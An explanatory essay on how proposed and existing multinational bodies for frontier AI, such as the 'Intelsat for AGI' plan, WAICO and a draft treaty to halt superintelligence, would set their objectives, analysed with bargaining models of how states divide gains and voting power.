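# How jointly governed bodies for frontier AI set their objectives and weigh their members' preferences

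## What a jointly governed AI body is and what it has to decide

A jointly governed AI body is an institution through which several states, several firms, or both make decisions together about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a body might build these systems itself, limit how others build them, or cooperate more loosely by sharing research and writing standards. Its members want different things, so it needs a procedure for turning their preferences into one set of commitments. These commitments make up its objective, and they range from the opening sentence of the charter to the test result at which work has to stop.

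### The kinds of body, and which of them exist

In a joint development project, the members pool money, chips and staff to build frontier AI together. Nobody has founded one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build one without the United States and China. Another, more detailed plan puts the United States at the centre.

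That plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. MacAskill's version would have nine founding members (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany), which would pay one or more AI companies to develop AGI and promise not to do the largest training runs on their own. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is that other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the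 rest. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress that he doesn't plan to continue, and he expects the specifics to be wrong. It is still useful because it contains percentages and a draft treaty that a reader can check.

The same Forethought series proposes an agreement to limit development, a convention that would start when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The US would then pause frontier development for one month and call other nations together to draft treaties. This is a rather weak limit, since it binds one country for one month, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. No public reporting shows that states have signed anything stronger. The two kinds can overlap. MacAskill's project includes a limit, since members would need its permission for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations.

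General cooperation organisations have a softer remit of training, standards and shared research. One of them, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), now exists, at least on paper. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). By 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, though China's foreign ministry still spoke of preparations to get the organisation running. The Russian business site Клерк.ру reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but Russia's own decree accepting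 the agreement has the same date, so the site may have confused the two events. The United States is not a member, and in November China's ambassador in Washington was urging it to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

Firms can also form a body among themselves, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2023 when they founded the Frontier Model Forum.

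Two recent arrangements resemble a jointly governed body but fall short of joint decision-making. On 15 November 2026, the US-led Pax Silica coalition produced a declaration on AI supply chains, which ten states signed. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five working groups that the signatories propose to set up. The State Department's statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to a shared endeavour and a common baseline, but neither account mentions a vote or a charter. In February, the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong American objections, as reported in Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel only gives advice, which probably helps explain why a majority could overrule the United States.

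So in late 2026 the bodies that exist neither build frontier AI nor cap it, and the bodies that would do either are proposals.

MacAskill evaluates an international project by comparing it with three alternatives. Compared with a project run by the US government alone, it would restrain any single country and make a formal sharing of benefits more likely, but it would also involve more bureaucracy and more people who might leak secrets. Private companies under regulation would innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would race each other. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but MacAskill thinks it less feasible and more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. He tentatively favors the international project. Its appeal is that it would restrain the strongest country, but it is feasible only if that country supports it.

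### The decisions that make up an objective

It is better to think of a body's objective as at least six decisions than as one sentence, because two members can agree on one decision and disagree sharply about the next.

A jointly governed AI body first has to agree on its mission, but this settles less than its other decisions do. MacAskill's project would exist "to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. The WAICO agreement, as summarised by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also aims at "the benefit of all humanity". A phrase that suits both a US-led project and a Chinese-led organisation does little to determine what either should do. Members who agree on the mission can still disagree about how it applies. For example, two members might both want to prevent destabilising uses, but one thinks an AI that finds holes in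 foreign military networks is a perfect example of such a use, while the other considers it defence and wants to have it before anyone else does.

The members also have to decide on the alignment target, the values and rules an AI system is trained to follow, which developers often write down in a "model spec" or constitution. MacAskill would have the members agree on constraints, for instance that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. This rules out the crudest abuse but leaves many disagreements unresolved. For example, an official might ask the model to help design a surveillance programme that is legal in the official's own country. One member might want the model to follow local law, while another might want it to refuse everywhere, since its own citizens may be among the people watched. The constraint doesn't settle this disagreement, because neither position requires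 loyalty to one country. Even states that only buy the finished system have a stake, because, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, the developers' values and design choices affect every application built on the model.

Agreeing on how much risk to accept and how fast to proceed is harder still. MacAskill's draft treaty defines a "safe" model partly as one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, but "minimise" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Suppose testers put the chance of losing control of the next model at one in a thousand, and think six more months of work would halve it. A member that fears a rival four months behind will want to go ahead, while a member with no prospect of winning any race will ask why the rest of the world should carry the risk. MacAskill hopes to soften this conflict by getting the project far enough ahead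 that it can pause, and thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable, though this helps only while the members agree that they are ahead.

Deploying a model and releasing its weights are separate choices. Deploying a model lets people use it, usually through servers that the operator controls and can switch off. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. No one can recall the weights once they are released. A member with modest data centres of its own might reasonably want them so that no foreign government could cut off its access, while a member worried about bioweapons would reasonably refuse to release them because no one could cut off a dangerous user. Abecassis and colleagues warn that providers of closed models can restrict or end the service, and they also expect security agencies to resist the release of the most dangerous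 models.

The formula for dividing benefits greatly affects what each member receives. MacAskill reserves 10% of the project's equity for all countries "in good standing", roughly those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members. Half of this is divided equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualify, each gets about 0.026% of the equity from the equal half. From the other half, a state with 1.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people gets nearly 0.9%, and a state of one million gets about 0.0006%. The small state would prefer to divide everything equally among countries, the large one would prefer to divide it by population, and both can call their preference fair. Access to models and computing power is also in dispute. At what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes as WAICO's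 first summit, an Iranian diplomat asked for this access to be affordable and non-discriminatory for all countries, which members that own the computing power may oppose.

The last decision is whom to admit, which affects later decisions because new members take part in them. Suppose a rival power with strong AI laboratories offers to invest and accepts the rules. One member wants to admit it, believing it will race the body if left out. Another expects it to steal the model weights if admitted.

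### How unequal the members are

These disagreements would be difficult among equals, and the members are nothing like equals. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of global AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They also give counts for October 2025, in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia:

| Holder | H100 equivalents | Compared with the US |
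|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 1 |
| China | 231,000 | about 1/5 |
| The other six G7 countries together | 79,000 | about 1/14 |

The figures are a year old, in a field where firms build quickly, and they rest on data about AI supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI, so they are best read as rough ratios. They also don't show who owns the machines. A chip can be in one country and belong to a company from another, which is why Abecassis and colleagues advise their proposed partnership to avoid both foreign locations and foreign owners.

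The same memo projects that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. It concludes that no middle power could keep up on its own without something like a wartime economy.

Other resources are spread more evenly. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the US and China, though this count is generous because it includes, for example, a Canadian working at a Californian company. A few countries also control essential steps in chipmaking, which is why MacAskill picks the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members.

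A member's preference is what it would choose if the decision were its alone. Its bargaining power is its ability to get terms close to that preference. This depends largely on its outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out or leaves. The United States can stay out and still build frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues say that most other countries have two poor outside options, which are to depend on American or Chinese systems or to use less AI and fall behind. A country in that position will accept terms that the United States would reject.

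Voting rules turn some of this power into formal rights. In a weighted vote, members hold different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what they invested. A supermajority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds. A veto is one member's ability to block a decision alone, and a charter can create one without using the word. If three members hold 52, 30 and 18 votes, the first decides everything under simple majority, and the other two can't change the result. Under a two-thirds rule, the first needs the support of either of the others. Those two still can't pass anything without the first, so the first has a veto.

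### One decision from charter to data centre

In MacAskill's project, the founders would write a list of nine major decisions, one of which is when to deploy a new model. If they left deployment off the list, the US could decide every launch alone with its 52% of the votes. Much of the argument over deployment would therefore take place years before the model exists, in the founding negotiations, where a country's alternatives to joining matter more than its arguments.

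Next, a company trains the model and somebody tests it. The board of governors, made up of government representatives, will learn about the model mostly from reports that other people wrote. Whoever chooses the tests and decides when the results are ready therefore has influence that isn't reflected in the voting shares. The draft treaty also doesn't define "deploy", so it is unclear whether a company needs permission to have the model do research for the company's own staff. If it doesn't, the most consequential use of the model could begin months before the governors meet.

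The members then vote, and a major decision takes two thirds of the weighted votes and, in MacAskill's summary though not in his draft treaty, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. A launch needs votes from both the US and other members. If the vote fails, the model presumably isn't launched, so members who want delay need only enough votes to block. The result that follows when a body doesn't decide is called the reversion point. A charter under which models launched unless two thirds objected would give the advantage to members who want to launch, even if the membership and votes stayed the same.

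Finally, a company subject to some government has to carry out the body's decisions, on machines located in some country. In MacAskill's proposal, half of the project's computing capacity would be in the US. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that in June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic said it had to restrict foreign access. Similar controls could block a joint body's decision to give every member a model on the same day. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards against a US takeover. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and, if the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders. These safeguards can stop a model from running, but they can't make the host country run it for anyone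 else.

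## How bargaining power shapes the founding terms

While states are still writing a charter, they have no voting rule to settle disagreements, and any of them can refuse to sign. The terms therefore depend heavily on their outside options, meaning what each state would get without an agreement. Economists often analyse such negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It gives every party the value of its outside option plus a share of the gain from agreement.

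### How the Nash solution divides a gain

Suppose n parties negotiate. Party i gets xᵢ if they agree and its outside option, dᵢ, if they don't. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states the rule for any number of parties: among the agreements that leave nobody below its outside option, pick the one with the largest product of gains,

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

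If some parties have more bargaining power for reasons other than their outside options, each gain gets an exponent, which is that party's weight. The weights add up to one:

(x₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

When n parties divide a fixed total V that they all value in the same units, each party i gets its outside option dᵢ plus a share of the gain from agreement. That gain is V − D, where D is the sum of the outside options. Party i gets dᵢ + (V − D)/n if the weights are equal and dᵢ + wᵢ(V − D) if they are not.

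Suppose a joint project is worth 100 points, where points stand for everything a government wants from the deal, including votes, access to models and clauses in the alignment target. Country A could get 40 on its own, and B and C could get 10 each, so agreement adds 40 to the 60 they would have separately. With equal bargaining weights, each gains 13.3, so A ends up with 53.3 and B and C with 23.3 each. If A has a weight of one half and the others have one quarter each, A gets 60 and the others get 20 each.

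Giving the strong party a large weight in a bargaining model explains a lopsided treaty only if the weight has an observable source. Patience is one possible source. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, analyse two parties who take turns making offers and whose only reason to agree sooner is that the deal loses value with delay. If offers follow each other quickly, a party for whom the deal loses value half as fast as it does for its opponent gets two thirds of the total. The US might be the more patient side, since its companies keep training models during the talks, though a close race with China would make it less patient. This result does not extend to three parties. Binmore and colleagues give a three-party example in which any division can be the outcome, provided the parties are reasonably patient.

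Nash derived the unweighted rule from four conditions. No other available agreement would be better for every party. Parties in identical positions get identical results. Changing the units used to measure a party's payoff doesn't change the agreement, and neither does removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen. Weighted versions drop the condition about identical positions. The model requires unanimity and assumes that the parties are highly rational and can accurately compare how much they want different things. That last assumption fits AI badly, since no government knows what AGI would be worth to it or what would happen if somebody else built it first. So the numbers in these examples show which way a change pushes the terms, but they aren't forecasts.

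Fear of failed talks can also weaken a party's bargaining position. Kıbrıs describes the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff, from 0 to 1, that the candidate may keep on European goods. If neither side minds risk, they settle on 0.5. If the candidate becomes more risk-averse, the tariff drops to one third, which is better for the EU. A small state that fears being left out of AGI is in much the same position as the candidate.

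### Why forming a bloc can backfire

In the Forethought note "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill advises a small group of non-US democracies to form a coalition before making a deal with the US. He expects this to give them more bargaining power and make them a more meaningful check on American power. In the simplest version of the model, this intuitive expectation is wrong.

If B and C negotiate as one party, their outside options still add up to 20 and the gain is still 40, but two parties share the gain instead of three. The bloc gets its outside options plus half the gain, or 20 + 20 = 40, so B and C fall from 23.3 to 20 each, while A rises to 60. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that joining a coalition can hurt its members, and economists now call this the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox.

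The bloc can make up the loss by improving its joint outside option. If this option is worth d, the bloc gets 30 + d/2 under equal weights:

| How B and C negotiate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| As a bloc with an outside option of 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| As a bloc with an outside option of 33.3 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| As a bloc with an outside option of 40 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

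The paradox arises because B and C can each block the project before they merge, and so each gets a third of the gain. After merging they have only one veto between them. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes this as a loss of "rights to talk", meaning chances to make a proposal. In its example, two players face a stronger third. If the two can produce 2.5 together, compared with 1 each alone, bargaining as a unit raises each one's share from 1.219 to 1.25. If private information limits their joint output to 2, bargaining as a unit lowers each share from 1.135 to 1.125. Even then, each gets 1.167 if the pair keeps its chances to propose in proportion to its size. Likewise, if B and C keep two thirds of the bargaining weight after merging, they lose nothing, and an outside option of 40 brings them 26.7 each. A bloc should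 therefore coordinate its demands but not agree to be counted as one member.

The paradox looks stranger when applied to MacAskill's nine founding members. With equal weights, the eight countries other than the US would get eight ninths of the gain if they negotiated separately but only half if they negotiated as a bloc. Yet New Zealand could not plausibly get a ninth of the gain from AGI by threatening to stay out, because the US would go ahead without it.

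The assumption of pure bargaining, in which nothing happens unless everybody signs, fails here. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, found that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining but can be profitable in other settings. Suppose in the example that A needs only one partner and could make 90 with either B or C. C then can't ask for more than 10, because A and B would do better without it. The same limit applies to B, so A takes 80. If B and C can commit to signing only together, the division goes back to 60, 20 and 20, which doubles what each of them gets.

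MacAskill's advice is therefore good for countries that the US could replace, but less clearly so for those it can't. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, might do better on its own than New Zealand would, and so has less reason to join seven others in refusing. The advice also depends on members staying in the bloc. In the example, A could offer B 25 to leave, which would make both better off than under the bloc's deal and return C to 10.

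Binmore and colleagues distinguish between what a party gets while talks continue and what it would get by walking out. In their two-party model, the option of walking out affects the deal only if it is worth more than what the party would get by bargaining, because otherwise the other party knows it will stay. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that this prediction performed well against the conventional method, which treats every outside option as the starting point for dividing the gain.

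This weakens the position of a bloc that has planned an alternative but not started it. If B and C are already running a project that yields 40 between them during the talks, they get 25 each, as in the table. If they would start it only after the talks failed, A can ignore it, since they would already get 40 between them by bargaining. The middle-power project proposed in the *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues would probably give its members little leverage until somebody started building it. The US doesn't have this problem because its companies are already building frontier AI.

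A bloc's internal decision rule also affects the terms it gets. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that each have to ratify an agreement. A group's total share rises with the supermajority it needs for ratification but doesn't depend on how many members it has. A bloc that needed the consent of three quarters of its members could therefore credibly ask for more than one that needed half. The US already has this advantage when an agreement is a treaty, which two thirds of the Senate must approve. But bargaining as a group also makes talks more likely to fail, according to *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023), because members favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, partly because such offers reveal how far the other side will go.

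Joining forces can also help when the members face separate opponents. *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* (Chae and Heidhues) studies two cable television operators that merge while negotiating with different broadcasters in different markets. In each negotiation, the merged firm can count on income from the other negotiation, and its two halves share the risk of a breakdown, so under certain conditions it can bargain more boldly. Middle powers could copy this by buying from several AI companies at once. The approach wouldn't help a bloc that faced the same American negotiators on every issue.

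### What the inducements and threats are worth

If the US and a bloc bargain with equal weights over a joint project worth V, the bloc gets half of (V + its own outside option − the US outside option). The bloc can get more by making the project more valuable, improving its own outside option or worsening that of the US. MacAskill lists five inducements and five threats that might bring the US into the project he proposes.

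The inducements mostly make the project more valuable. Cost sharing is the easiest to quantify. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the equity he reserves for non-members is free and investors buy all the rest, the eight other founders would pay about $170 billion of a run that size, and later investors about $260 billion. But he also wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. At three times the size, the US would get a much larger project, but its share would cost about 1.7 times as much as the entire original run.

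Two more inducements concern talent. Foreign researchers may grow nervous about helping to build something that leaves the US wholly dominant, and the best American researchers may not want to work for a government project under heavy security rules. An international project could ease both worries. Neither inducement requires a threat, but their value depends on how many researchers feel this way. MacAskill also counts additional checks and balances as a benefit to the US, though a president who wanted fewer checks would see them as a drawback.

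The last inducement is a secure supply of chips, including priority over other buyers and promises not to supply countries such as China. This offer has value only if the US doubts it would get the chips anyway, so it depends on the threat to withhold them.

A threat improves the bloc's terms if carrying it out would hurt the US more than the bloc. Suppose the US would lose 15 points from an embargo on chipmaking equipment and the bloc would lose 8. The bloc would gain 3.5 points in the agreement, half the difference. But the US also has to believe that the bloc would impose the embargo. As Binmore and colleagues note, an opponent can dismiss a threat as bombast unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. Nash studied a game in which both sides choose their threats before bargaining, but those threats are binding, and governments rarely have a way to bind themselves like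 that.

The chip embargo is probably the most serious of the threats that would hurt the US. No American firm could quickly replace the Dutch machines. But an embargo mainly affects future supply, and the chips already in American data centres would keep running. The Netherlands would also lose one of its most important export businesses. MacAskill suggests that the supplier countries could sell to China instead, which would replace some of the lost income, but an American ally would be strengthening a state that it may fear more than it fears the US. His founding group also excludes Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, so the bloc wouldn't control the whole supply chain. The US could retaliate too, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

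The other threats look weaker. A ban on American AI products would reduce American firms' revenue, but if AGI is as productive as MacAskill expects, the countries that refused it would suffer most. A government can forbid its citizens to work on American AI projects, but it can't easily enforce this against people who already live in California, and some would change their citizenship. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war, but it's hard to imagine Canada or Australia doing any of these to the US. A threat by another nuclear power would not give the middle powers better terms.

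A rival project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI", would improve the bloc's own alternative to a deal. Governments would get something for their money even if the talks failed, which makes this threat more believable than an embargo. But the other G7 countries have far less computing capacity than the US, so they would need years to catch up. MacAskill places this option in "longer timeline worlds". He also suggests that the bloc could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. This would be faster, but Nvidia is an American company and the US could stop the sale.

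MacAskill argues that many of the threats would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close, because they would fear total disempowerment. But starting a rival project, arguably the most credible threat, only works if AGI is still some way off. A bloc that waits until everyone is alarmed will be willing to threaten more, but it will have less time to build a rival project.

MacAskill responds to doubts about credibility by arguing that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the US would keep control of most decisions. A simple calculation partly supports this. If joining on the bloc's terms would leave the US 2 points worse off and the threatened action would leave it 20 points worse off, the US should agree if it sees more than a 10% chance that the bloc would follow through. But such a weak threat can only win a small concession, and an American government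 might see needing other members' votes for major decisions as a very large one.

The US can also make threats, and they are easier to carry out. In MacAskill's plan, only members could buy frontier chips, and countries that kept training frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. Such penalties persuade countries to join, but they also worsen the terms those countries get. If they cut B's and C's outside options from 10 to 5 in the original example, A would get 56.7 instead of 53.3, and B and C would fall to 21.7 each.

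Such penalties make sense, at least in an agreement to limit development, because a country outside the agreement would benefit from the members' restraint while it went on training models. Climate agreements have the same weakness. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which countries join only if they gain individually. Without extra incentives, these models typically produce agreements with two to four members. In the paper's own example, making countries pay to leave can produce a larger stable group. A joint development project is less exposed to free-riding, because it can withhold its models from countries that stay out.

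### Whether the leader joins at all

A country that is far enough ahead may prefer to race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this choice in *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology for AI chips. A processor on the device would prove what the chip had computed or block computations that broke agreed rules.

In the model, two countries either cooperate or race. Each values an equal agreement at 1. Winning the race is worth W, and losing is worth 0. With probability q, the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. If a country would win with probability p, racing is worth W × (1 − q) × p to it, and it prefers the agreement when this is below 1.

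Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for W, the value of winning relative to the agreement, and 0.1 for q, the chance of catastrophe without an agreement. The 1.5 is a compromise between states that want ever more resources, whose W might be anywhere from 2 to 10, and states that mostly want to keep what they have, whose W would be near 1. They base q on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but set it higher because their scenario has no coordination and includes lesser catastrophes. With these values, a country prefers the agreement unless it has more than a 74% chance of winning.

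They built the model mainly to study whether states would cheat on an existing agreement, but they also apply it to the decision to join, where the leader starts with a higher p. They write that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. With the values above, that leader wouldn't join, because racing would be worth 1.08. The chance of catastrophe would have to exceed one in six for it to join.

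They suggest that the laggard could offer a reluctant leader concessions until the agreement was worth more to the leader than racing. The smallest sufficient concession here is 0.08. But the leader knows that the laggard would accept an agreement that left it with only 0.3, because racing is worth just 0.27 to it. If the two can divide the total value of 2 freely, the Nash bargaining solution with equal weights gives the leader about 70% and the laggard 30%. The leader might take its extra share as votes or as data centres on its own territory, both of which MacAskill proposes offering the US.

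One might object that this overstates the leader's strength, because a race that ends in catastrophe is a terrible outside option for the leader too. In the model the objection is partly right. Keeping W at 1.5 and the leader's chance of winning at 80%, the division changes as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Racing is worth to leader | Racing is worth to laggard | Leader's share of agreement | Laggard's share |
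|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 70% | 30% |
| 33% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 65% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 59% | 41% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 52% | 48% |

The risk of catastrophe reduces both sides' outside options by the same proportion, so the leader loses more because its outside option is worth more. But the effect is modest at the levels of risk that Aarne and Petrie consider. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe raises the laggard's share only from 30% to 35%, although it also makes the leader willing to negotiate.

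Fear of catastrophe helps the laggard only if the leader shares it. Suppose the leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the laggard puts it at 50%. The laggard then gets 25% of the total, less than the 29% it would get if it were as optimistic as the leader, because it expects to do worse without an agreement. A weaker state would therefore do better to convince Washington of the danger than to announce its own fear. But the evidence that persuades American officials that AI is dangerous may also persuade them that it is powerful. If W rises from 1.5 to 2, a leader with an 80% chance of winning will join an equal agreement only when the chance of catastrophe is above 37.5%.

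Aarne and Petrie point out that the model is unrealistic in two ways. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI, while most states would surely prefer defeat. Correcting this makes racing more attractive, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. The model also holds the risk fixed, but a country that is almost certain to win can give up some of its lead to make its systems safer. A leader two years ahead could spend six months on testing and still win, so fear of catastrophe might lead it to slow down on its own without sharing anything. That fear helps weaker states more when the race is close and the leader can slow down safely only if its rivals do too.

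## Who is admitted and whose preferences count

A founding agreement reflects only the preferences of the states that negotiate it, so the choice of members settles much of the objective before anyone votes. If every member wants a year of testing before a launch, the body hardly needs a procedure for disagreements about testing, but if half of them would launch immediately, the charter will probably require "appropriate" testing without specifying further.

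Political scientists describe a trade-off between the breadth and depth of cooperation. A large group of states represents more people but usually agrees on less than a small, like-minded one. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states choose membership rules to suit the problem they face. They expect restricted membership where states are tempted to cheat, because a small group can exclude those that wouldn't contribute. They expect the same where states are unsure what the others want, because a demanding entry test deters applicants who aren't serious. Where the main problem is how to divide costs and benefits, they expect broad membership, because more members make more trades possible. Frontier AI has all of these problems at once, so no single size of body follows from the theory.

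### Why the order of admission matters

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that a body can keep more of its depth as it grows if it admits members in sequence, starting with the states keenest to cooperate.

The voting rule matters a great deal here. For example, five states might be deciding how many months of testing a model needs before launch. They want 12, 10, 8, 3 and 1 months, and each prefers a rule closer to its own figure. Each state has one vote, any change needs two thirds of the votes, and no testing rule exists at the start.

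| Who founds the body | Rule once all five are members |
|---|---|
| All five together | Less than 6 months |
| The three most cautious states | 10 months |
| The three least cautious states | 3 months |

If all five states start together, four have to agree, and the state that wants 3 months would rather have no rule than one longer than 6 months. If the three most cautious states start alone, they settle on 10 months. After the other two join, three of the five want a shorter period, but changing it takes four votes. If the three least cautious states start alone, they settle on 3 months, and the three states that later want a longer period also lack a fourth vote. Under a simple majority, the period would end up at 8 months in all three cases.

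So the founders can set a rule that most of the eventual members dislike. This works well if the founders are cautious, and Downs and colleagues assume that the keenest cooperators will be. In AI, the states with the resources to start a development project may be the ones least willing to slow down. Cautious founders would have trouble recruiting, because a state that wants 1 month of testing won't accept 10 unless membership brings it something else, such as access to models or chips.

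### Two designs built around the United States

The proposals for joint bodies draw the boundary in four main ways:

| Design | Who decides at first | Who is left out | Likely objective | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allies | The US and eight allies | China, Russia, India, France and most other states | Build AGI ahead of rivals, with some shared control | The US alone, or any four founders |
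| US–China core | The US and China | All other states, though the rules bind them too | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Either state |
| Middle powers | Mid-sized economies with AI resources | The US and China | Build independent frontier models, or prevent superintelligence | Depends on the charter, but neither leading power |
| Open membership | Any state that joins | States that stay away | Access, standards and shared evidence | In WAICO, just over a third of those voting |

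MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed proposal for a US-led group. Its nine founding countries have about 750 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Most are military allies of the US and worry about the same rivals, so they could agree to stay ahead of China without much debate, but they would find it harder to agree on how much of that lead to give up for safety. The US could block any major decision with its 52% of the votes, and any four founders could too if the charter required two thirds of them to consent.

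Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for American participation. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the US could have set up a satellite system alone but was willing to give up some control for the public relations benefits of an international organisation. It might be less willing to give up control over AGI for those benefits, because AGI matters far more to American security than relaying telephone calls did.

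Pax Silica, the existing coalition closest to this design, has the much narrower objective of securing supply chains. The European Commission has joined on behalf of the whole EU, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. Pax Silica has attracted a broad set of partners partly because they don't have to share control of a model.

A body with a US–China core would include the main rival. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (This is David Abecassis, not Adrien Abecassis, the first author of the *Blueprint*.) The institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The group wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter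 than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. That might take decades.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the limits should eventually apply in every country, but the Executive Council that governs the agreement would start with only the US and China. Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement can work without these two, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few governments have to consent to changes. With only two members, neither can outvote the other, so each has a veto. The council could later admit states with significant power or control over some part of AI development. The US and China would presumably insist on keeping their vetoes, since a third member could otherwise side with one against the other.

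The resulting objective is far stricter than MacAskill's. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval for those above 10²², whereas MacAskill's project would require permission only above 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues note that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A university in Nairobi with 20 such chips would have to move them into a monitored facility, even though Kenya had no vote on the limit.

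Scher and colleagues want to cover Kenya because developers in countries outside a pause could catch up. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, and suggest offering reluctant ones security and access to AI infrastructure. If that fails, the coalition would impose sanctions and, as a last step, disrupt the projects of countries that still refuse.

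The weakness is that two rivals will find it easier to agree on limits for everybody else than for themselves. The ban in the draft applies to both of them, but its thresholds can be changed after the treaty takes effect, and the states outside the council would have little say in that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some authoritarian risk, though they think less than the present course does. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The nearest thing so far, though still far from a council that can close a data centre, is a US–China dialogue on AI announced on 26 September 2026, which a commentary in The Business Times' *Waico* describes as a pragmatic attempt to set guardrails.

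### Middle powers on their own

A coalition that excludes both the US and China has no member that can dictate terms by threatening to act alone. It also lacks about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, based on figures in the *Blueprint*.

The prospective members of the *Blueprint*'s partnership share a fear of depending on foreign models, so its objective would be to protect their sovereignty, democratic values and competitiveness by building frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues compare the partnership with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions. They argue that only the partnership would do all three of the following: compete at the frontier, protect sovereignty and remain affordable. The comparison is a little generous to the partnership, because they judge the other strategies by their known weaknesses and the partnership by what it might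 achieve.

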